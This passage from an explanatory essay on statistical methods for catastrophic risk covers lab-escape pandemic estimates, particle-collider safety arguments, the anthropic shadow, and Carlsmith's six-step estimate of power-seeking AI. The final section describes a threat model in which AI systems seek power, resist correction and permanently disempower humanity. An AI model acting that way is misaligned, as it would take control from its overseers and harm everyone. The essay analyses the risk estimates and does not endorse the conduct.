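The two papers gave ranges that were too narrow because they left out most of the uncertainty. An analyst who gives every input a range can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the analyst's best guess for each is 1%. The analyst is 90% confident that each true value is within a factor of ten of that guess, between 0.1% and 10%, and the errors in the three guesses are independent. Multiplying the ends of the ranges gives:

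- All low ends: 0.1% × 0.1% × 0.1% = 1 in a billion
- All high ends: 10% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 1,000

This range covers six orders of magnitude, but independent errors usually cancel in part, so the true answer is rarely near either end.

A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this. If each input has a lognormal distribution (a bell curve when plotted in powers of ten), about 90% of the results lie between 1 in 54 million and 1 in 18,500, a range of about three and a half orders of magnitude.

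With lognormal inputs, simple arithmetic gives the same answer. Each input's range extends one power of ten on either side of the best guess. If the errors are independent, the squares of these distances add, so the product's range extends √(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73 powers of ten on either side, or 3.46 in total. A range of six powers of ten would contain the true value about 99.6% of the time, so calling it a 90% range greatly exaggerates the uncertainty.

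The errors may not be independent. If the analyst bases all three guesses on records that miss many accidents, all three are likely to be too low. When *r* is the correlation between any two of the errors, measured in powers of ten, the total width is:

2 × √(3 + 6*r*)

| Correlation between errors | Width of the 90% range, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 |
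| 1 | 6.0 |

Multiplying the ends of the ranges is therefore correct only when the errors are perfectly correlated. A simulation that assumes independence without good reason makes the range too narrow. An analyst can include the correlation directly or use a causal network to model what the steps have in common.

The simulation also shows that multiplying best guesses can understate the risk. In the independent case, the three best guesses multiply to one in a million, but the simulated probabilities average about 1 in 50,000, which is nearly 20 times higher. The average is the right figure for a single period. Longer chains of judged probabilities can have the same problem.

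Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the expected death toll by multiplying the low ends of their ranges together and the high ends together. Their inputs give about 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths per laboratory per year. If the ranges for spread, share infected and fatality rate were independent 90% ranges with lognormal distributions, the combined 90% range would be about 5,000 to 630,000. A simulation that combined them this way would be more accurate, but it would still treat the 0.2% infection rate, the main point of disagreement, as certain.

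### Whether the written chain exposed bias

According to Rozell, Fouchier responded to Lipsitch's figures at a symposium in December 2014 by saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." A month later he published his own. Because he set out every step, critics could find the statistical errors and see which factors were assumptions, which they can't do with a personal estimate such as Hubinger's.

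All eight of Fouchier's changes lower the estimated risk. He was defending his own field, and he disclosed his research funding and a related patent. But the direction of the changes does not prove bias, because an unusually safe laboratory would also justify mostly downward changes. Lipsitch and Inglesby found a more telling inconsistency. Fouchier had once called the virus he created "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but now argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. They replied that, if so, the experiments are also less useful for identifying dangerous viruses in nature.

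Lipsitch and Inglesby also had a position to defend, since they wanted the experiments paused. They listed five reasons why their estimate might be too high and three why it might be too low, but did not adjust the figures for any of them. They left it to impartial assessors to decide how much extra safeguards should lower the estimate.

The US National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that officials asked their firm for the absolute risk of an accident, but that the data allowed only comparisons between risks. They identified human error as the main source of risk but found only one set of measurements of it from biological laboratories, so they had to take most error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

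Gryphon's draft did include a rough absolute figure of one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. According to Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, the team knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but assumed for the calculation that three had happened unnoticed. Klotz doubted that there had been so few, because a flu researcher who falls ill will probably assume they caught it outside work. So the independent assessors also had to guess the infection rate, one of the main inputs in dispute.

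In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) took Gryphon's report to suggest a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic from accidents in US research. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. The final range alone does not show that Gryphon's researchers considered the data too poor for an absolute estimate.

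Rozell concluded that the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence, and that another calculation was unlikely to settle the matter. Better records could settle part of it. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish accident data by biosafety level, and Ritterson and Casagrande called for a national database that includes near misses. By December 2025, the US government had still not set up a single body to assess the combined risk from its laboratories, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

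## Particle colliders: allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Fouchier calculated that flu would escape from his laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years, but critics found several mistakes in his argument. Physicists have published even smaller probabilities of disaster at particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is usually far greater than a probability this small, and three researchers at Oxford proposed a way to allow for such mistakes.

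### The safety reviews

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. But he also mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks, and compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the strangelet controversy seems to have begun with this attempt at reassurance. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a team that included Wilczek, then examined three possible disasters:

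- The collider could create a black hole that swallows the Earth.
- Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent collision could then start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A strangelet with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei and turn them into more strange matter, until it had consumed the planet.

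They argued that known physics rules out all three, and added evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough for a bubble to have reached the Earth by now, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime. The ratio of these numbers puts the chance of vacuum decay at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For strangelets, they pointed out that the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei.

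Dar, De Rújula and Heinz pointed out a gap in the Moon argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). A strangelet created by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon might move so fast that it would break up before doing any harm, whereas one created in a collider, where two beams meet head-on, could be almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them, so astronomers would see many more stellar explosions than they do. Dar and colleagues calculated from this that the risk from RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

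This argument also has a gap, because strangelets that decay quickly would disappear before reaching a star but might last long enough to cause a disaster in a laboratory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent examined several such loopholes but noted that they do not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

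Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also objected to how physicists interpreted their results. Dar and colleagues had calculated an upper limit, so the true risk could be zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. Over RHIC's planned ten years the limit was 2 in 100 million, which for 6 billion people means up to 120 expected deaths. A collider that ran for 500 million years at that rate would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

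Jaffe and colleagues originally described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such comments after Kent's criticism. According to Kent, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in April 2003.

In the next major review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues assessed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They estimated that cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe had already matched 10³¹ complete LHC programmes. They gave no probability of disaster and concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". However, one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to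 *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a safety report can only give the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. A disaster must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

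P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things both being true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is:

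P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

With these inputs, the estimated risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

| Stated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
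| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ makes no practical difference. Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong barely changes a stated risk of 10%. It can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but a stated risk close to zero has almost no room to fall.

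### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. Other researchers had estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the share of papers that are seriously flawed, because journals do not retract all of them.

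The retraction rate in medicine is only a rough guide to collider safety. Only about 62% of retractions were for honest mistakes, physics may have fewer errors than medicine, and a flawed paper can still reach the right conclusion. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest looking separately at whether the theory (T), the model that applies it to the case (M) and the calculation (C) are right.

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

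Lord Kelvin estimated from the rate at which the Earth loses heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong because the theory he relied on was incomplete, as no one yet knew that radioactive decay produces more heat. The predicted yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was wrong because of a bad model. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

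Calculation errors are common even when lives are at stake. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for a simple calculation. The strangelet argument by Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the annual risk they calculated. In 2015, Kent corrected a limit that he had accidentally doubled in his critique.

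Independent teams who repeat the calculation can find slips, but they may share the same mistaken theory.

### The probability nobody knows

The method depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. They argue that the collider's supporters should have to justify a low value. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and 6.5 billion people are alive, the risk of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues consider that too low to assume without further argument.

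Jaffe and colleagues offer part of such an argument. They point out that a gap in the cosmic-ray evidence does not make dangerous strangelets more likely. A strangelet disaster would still require four conditions, each of which specialists consider improbable. If each condition had an independent 10% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 0.01%, well below 0.15%. But the 10% is only an illustration, and one mistake about the underlying theory could make several conditions more likely at once.

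The chance of disaster also depends on the type of flaw. A misplaced decimal point in a safety report would leave most of the reasons for thinking a collider safe intact, while a basic mistake about gravity might remove many of them. A careful analyst would estimate the chance separately for each type.

The method works better when there is another estimate to fall back on. If Fouchier's argument about his laboratory is wrong, the accident records still suggest a risk of at least 0.01% per year. A reader who thought there was only a 1% chance that he was wrong would calculate:

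P(X) ≈ 1% × 0.01% = 1 in a million per year

This is about 33,000 times his figure. His critics had already found errors, so a 1% chance of a flaw is generous to him. There are no accident records for colliders, and the corrected figure depends on a personal judgement. Readers can at least see that judgement in the formula and substitute their own.

### Doubting the correction

Ord and colleagues could also be wrong, and so could anyone who corrects them, which means the process might never end. They reply with an example. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and the report's one in a billion should stand, the estimate is:

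0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is still 100 times the report's figure. But this example only covers the possibility that their correction is too large. If there is a 10% chance that the probability of disaster after a flaw is 10% instead of 0.1%, the average is about 1.1%, and the overall risk rises from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million. Further rounds of doubt can therefore raise or lower the estimate. An analyst can stop when another round would no longer change the decision.

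Some people worry that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists have described specific ways in which one might cause a disaster.

### Adding independent arguments

A second safety argument can reduce the risk that remains if the first one fails. Suppose each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if both are flawed is also one in 1,000. If the flaws are independent, they add one in a billion to the risk. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that both arguments rest on the same false assumption, that possibility alone adds one in 10 million, 100 times as much. Kent warned that the theoretical and empirical arguments about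 RHIC are not independent, because physicists need theory to interpret the evidence from cosmic rays.

The LHC review has three arguments about black holes, based partly on a longer study by Giddings and Mangano:

1. Any tiny black hole should evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, an effect that most physicists accept but nobody has observed directly.
2. If such black holes did not evaporate, most of those created by cosmic rays would have an electric charge. The charge would make them stop inside the Earth, which has survived.
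3. Black holes that had lost their charge could pass through the Earth, but very dense stars would stop them, and astronomers can see that those stars have survived too.

These arguments are not fully independent, but the connection between the first two strengthens the case for safety. A black hole would lose its charge through a process based on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, black holes would probably keep their charge, and the second argument would apply. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted further work on the chance that the whole case was flawed.

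### Can survivors trust their own history?

The second argument relies on the Earth's survival, and some researchers think the anthropic shadow, the gap in the record described earlier, biases this kind of evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be in a region that had survived so far by chance.

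They looked for evidence without this bias. The other planets, from Mercury to Neptune, have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and people could have seen it if one had. This does not help with vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach people as soon as they could see it, so they used the Earth's age for that case.

Habitable planets formed at different times, and the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would survive long enough for a late planet to produce observers. Suppose catastrophes strike a region once every billion years on average. If observers take equally long to evolve on both planets, one that formed 4 billion years before the Earth would be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the Earth to survive long enough to produce them. With one catastrophe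 every 10 billion years, the earlier planet would be only about 1.5 times as likely. The Earth's late formation is therefore evidence against frequent catastrophes.

Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with a model of when habitable planets formed. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years. Jaffe and colleagues' work suggested that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, so the annual risk from colliders would be below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). That limit depends on the planet model and on the factor of 1,000. It does not apply to technologies with no natural equivalent, such as engineered diseases.

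Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the idea to other natural disasters. In their example, there is a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Imagine 1,000 such worlds:

- 500 have no eruption, and people survive in all of them.
- 500 have an eruption, and people survive in 50 of them.

Only 50 of the 550 worlds with survivors, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 50%, 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the larger the gap. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates, based on history, of the chance of an event that would certainly kill everyone. They criticise the LHC review for using the survival of the solar system as evidence of safety.

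### The case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this bias does not exist. The calculation with 1,000 worlds assumes that the chance of an eruption is 50%, but people who study history are trying to estimate that chance. Their survival is evidence about it, because dangerous worlds rarely have survivors.

Suppose the chance of an eruption per period is either 50% or 1 in 11, and both seem equally likely at first. People have survived 11 periods and find evidence of one eruption, so the observed frequency is 1 in 11.

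| Evidence | Which chance it favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, there was one eruption | 50% | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

Among worlds with survivors, a record of one eruption favours the higher chance, as Ćirković and colleagues' reasoning suggests, but survival itself favours the lower chance much more strongly. The two effects together support the observed frequency exactly as much as if eruptions were harmless, because the 10% chance of surviving the one eruption is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out.

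Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat the planet's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth has essentially the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason why knowing "I am the one on Earth" should change the conclusion. An online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also defends the ordinary way of estimating such risks, though its author thought there was a high chance of having missed something.

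The dispute is not completely settled, because Thomas assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories about how to reason from one's own place in the world reject this, and Thomas expects it to remain controversial. But the Martian example makes a strong case, and defenders of the shadow need to explain what the person on Earth knows that the Martian does not. Beard and colleagues list the shadow among the problems with extrapolating from past events. If Thomas is right, it is not a problem, but analysts still have to deal with short records and changing conditions.

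For colliders, the dispute makes little practical difference. At 95% confidence, Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between catastrophes. Thomas's simpler calculation, which treats 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as ordinary evidence, gives at least 4.5 billion.

It matters more for one of Ord and colleagues' examples, the neglect of survivor bias in RHIC's safety case. They described this as a proven flaw that nobody corrected until the collider had been running for five years. If Thomas is right, it was not a flaw, and the physicists and philosophers who corrected it were mistaken. Either way, experts published a faulty argument about the end of the world, so a one in a thousand chance of error does not seem too pessimistic.

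## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI risk: multiplying uncertain steps

Anyone who breaks a catastrophe caused by AI into steps has to estimate every probability by judgment, because there are no records of such events. Fouchier and his critics could argue about accident records when they multiplied the steps to a laboratory-made pandemic. Carlsmith (2021) estimated AI risk in steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from roughly all of humanity by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. People might survive such an event, so his figure is not a probability of extinction.

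### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. His central worry is that power is useful for almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek it and to resist correction.

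He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
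| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains what raises or lowers each estimate. On the third premise, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many faults before anyone releases a system, but also expects some companies to misjudge the danger or to accept it under pressure from competitors. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the loss of all human power, but that a world that had let that much damage happen would already be doing badly.

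Readers can replace the probability of any step they disagree with. Someone who now considers the first premise certain, for example, can divide the product by 0.65 and get 7.9%.

Carlsmith also openly says that he has little confidence in the result. He calls it "highly-unstable" and reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used low values for every premise, the product was about 1%, and when he used high values, it was about 40%. As with the multiplied ranges for flu laboratories, this method exaggerates the spread if the errors are independent. He got a somewhat narrower range by drawing the inputs at random, but noted that this misses some of the connections between the premises.

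Carlsmith names two possible biases of his own. He talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom are in his circle because they worry about it. Hubinger and Katja Grace are among those he thanks for comments. He also suspects that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, which could bias him in the other direction. He says he tried to allow for both, but only "hazily".

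In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Small increases in those probabilities are enough to double the product. Raising the first five from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and leaving the sixth unchanged, would give 10.4%. Few people could explain why the chance that humanity loses control, for example, is 46% and not 40%.

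Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The median of their overall estimates was about 9%, but they disagreed widely. A few would not use Carlsmith's six steps at all. Later modellers fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers, and on that curve about one reviewer in ten would give an estimate above 17% and one in 20 above 27%.

### Froolow's simulation

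A health economist who writes as Froolow thought the usual way of multiplying such numbers hid something important, and entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is invented, and had said that an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, but assumed that AI would be invented, dropped his 2070 deadline, and separated disasters that people deliberately cause with AI from those in which AI is out of control. Only the out-of-control disasters counted towards the result.

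| Step, if the earlier ones are true | Average, all respondents | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use the systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are initially much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
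| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Average answer when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Froolow then ran a simulation 5,000 times. In each run, the computer picked a respondent's answer at random for each step separately, then multiplied the six answers. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is an average of all the runs, but not the arithmetic mean.

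Froolow explains that high and low answers do not cancel out in a product. Suppose four steps have a probability of 60% each and a fifth has 10%, so their product is about 1.3%. The last step cannot raise that figure even if it is certain, because no probability can exceed 100%. A single low answer can therefore make a whole run low, and a high answer at another step cannot offset it. Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

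That conclusion depends on whose answers go into the simulation. When Froolow used only answers from self-described experts, or used adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers instead, 35% to 40% of the runs fell below 3%, so on those inputs a low-risk world is less likely than not. The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

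### Why the method worked for aliens

Froolow took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet we see none. People often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a detectable civilisation lasts.

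Sandberg and colleagues use a simplified example to show how multiplying single estimates can mislead. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and that each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Someone who uses the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gets one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and the chance that there are none is only 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

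They did much the same with published scientific estimates, drawing a value for each factor at random. The mean number of civilisations was 53 million and the median was 100, yet there was a 30% chance of fewer than one. It is therefore not very surprising that we see no sign of other civilisations. They argue that the true uncertainty is larger still, because estimates of how readily life begins could reasonably differ by 200 orders of magnitude.

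In the simplified example, the expected number of civilisations is 100 with or without the uncertainty. The uncertainty changes the chance of getting none, because all the stars share the same nine factors. If one factor is tiny, it is tiny for every star, and all 100 billion may fail to produce a civilisation. But the probability for any one star is one in a billion in both calculations.

Carlsmith asks whether one event will happen by 2070. For a single event, only the average of the possible probabilities matters, as in the question about a single star and the first period of the example with a known and an unknown risk.

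### Which average to use

A small example shows how far the averages can differ. Suppose a disaster requires two independent steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely cases:

- Both are low: 10% × 10% = 1%
- Only the first is low: 10% × 90% = 9%
- Only the second is low: 90% × 10% = 9%
- Both are high: 90% × 90% = 81%

The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the median is 9%. To see which one suits a decision, imagine 400 worlds, 100 for each case. The disaster happens in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of them, or 25%. Suppose a government could prevent the disaster for certain at a tenth of the disaster's cost. An official who relied on the median would reject this as too expensive. But prevention in all 400 worlds would cost as much as 40 disasters and avert 100.

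The two steps may also move together, perhaps because both depend on how competent governments are. Then only two cases remain, 1% and 81%, and the mean rises to 41%. The general rule for two uncertain quantities is:

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two move together. Here it is 0.16, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the steps were independent would put it at 25%.

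Froolow's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, an analyst turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiplies all *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability. For the four cases above, this gives 12.5%, half the true frequency across the 400 worlds. The arithmetic mean of Froolow's simulated risks was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives almost the same result without a simulation.

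The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice for a different task, combining several people's estimates. If one forecaster says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and the first forecaster barely affects it. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%. It also treats 99.99% as a much stronger claim than 99%, and it has outperformed the arithmetic mean in two large comparisons of forecasting records.

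Froolow and the readers who objected disagreed partly about whether the simulation was combining experts' opinions or averaging over possible levels of risk. Combining experts' opinions requires guessing how much each expert knows. But once someone has decided which levels of risk are possible and how likely each one is, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. One reader proposed using both methods, by pooling people's answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds and then taking the arithmetic mean over any remaining uncertainty. Froolow called the preference for the geometric mean weak, and said the main point was that people should look at the whole distribution.

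An analyst who accepts the geometric mean for pooling still has to decide whether to pool before or after multiplying the steps. In Froolow's survey, pooling the answers to each step and then multiplying gives 18.7%, while multiplying first and then pooling the products gives 1.6%. The results differ by a factor of nearly 12, although the answers and the type of average are the same.

### What disagreement between respondents means

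Froolow's simulation treats the spread of answers as a spread of possible worlds. But if one person says 10% and another says 90%, they may have read the same evidence differently. Their disagreement doesn't imply that the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

Mixing answers from different people can also distort the estimate. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99% for all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from the two respondents, the mean drops to 2.6%, because most runs then contain several low numbers. Mixing is reasonable if the two disagree about each step for unrelated reasons, but it is a mistake if one is more optimistic about AI in general.

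Froolow looked for this pattern and found only modest correlations between answers to different steps. But when Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of shuffling them as in the simulation, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, but Froolow accepted that the shuffling might have roughly halved the result.

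The claim about low-risk worlds has another weakness, which a reader illustrated with balls drawn from urns. Someone who faces a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball could describe the situation in any of these ways:

| Description | Overall risk | Share of worlds with a risk below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the urns carry a risk of 9.9%, and half 10.1% | 10% | 0% |
| Half carry a risk of 1%, and half 19% | 10% | 50% |
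| Nine in ten carry a risk of 0.1%, and one in ten 99.1% | 10% | 90% |

All three are consistent with the same overall risk, so saying that we probably live in a low-risk world means little unless we know what distinguishes low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. Froolow answered with the example of a buyer who hears that houses in an area have a 10% annual chance of catching fire, then learns that one bad electrician wired some of them. Those houses have a 50% chance, and the rest have a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who wired the house before paying for expensive insurance or selling it.

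This is a good argument for research when, as with the electrician, there is already a fact to discover. Froolow thought the equivalent for AI might be whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over, because answers to that question separated the low-risk runs from the high-risk ones particularly well. The survey can show that respondents disagree about this, but not that a study could settle the question or that the answer doesn't depend on what people do next.

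### Whether a long chain lowers the estimate

When Carlsmith first shared his report online, a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. Any probability can be restated this way, so the objection alone does not show that 5% is wrong. But the two disagreed about where to start. The commenter thought the world already looked like one heading for this disaster, whereas Carlsmith began with a specific story and estimated how likely each part was.

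Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one possible error in such stories the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith describes two ways it could arise, and one is that people may not properly imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If AI had already caused $1 trillion of damage despite every warning, that would be strong evidence that the systems are hard to control and that governments respond badly, so the next step should look much more likely than it does today. The experts in Froolow's survey gave 76% for a step similar to one Carlsmith put at 40%, and using their number would nearly double his overall estimate.

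People may also hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. Someone who never goes above 90% will give six certain steps a combined probability of at most 53%, and 12 certain steps at most 28%. The result then depends on how many steps the author divides the scenario into.

Carlsmith told a commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he took the problem seriously but didn't think the solution was to stop breaking claims into parts. A person who judges the whole story at once may forget how many things it requires. The conjunction error described earlier supports his reply.

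He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He admits this is a weak check, because he already had the six-step answer in mind. The two versions are slightly inconsistent. The shorter one drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and some others, and its probability should be at least the longer one's 5.1%. The discrepancy is small compared with how much his estimate varies from day to day.

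Froolow's survey offers a better test, because it asked the same people for both kinds of estimate. Asked directly for the risk, they gave an average of 23.2%. Multiplying each person's answers to the six steps gives an average of 2.3%. Both averages are geometric means of odds. Froolow judged the answers consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, the product of the average answers to each step, but that product need not resemble what any respondent's answers imply. A few people with very low products pull the 2.3% down, and some answers were missing, so the tenfold gap may overstate the inconsistency. It still suggests that many respondents did not hold a consistent view, though we can't tell from it whether their direct answers were too high or their step answers too low.

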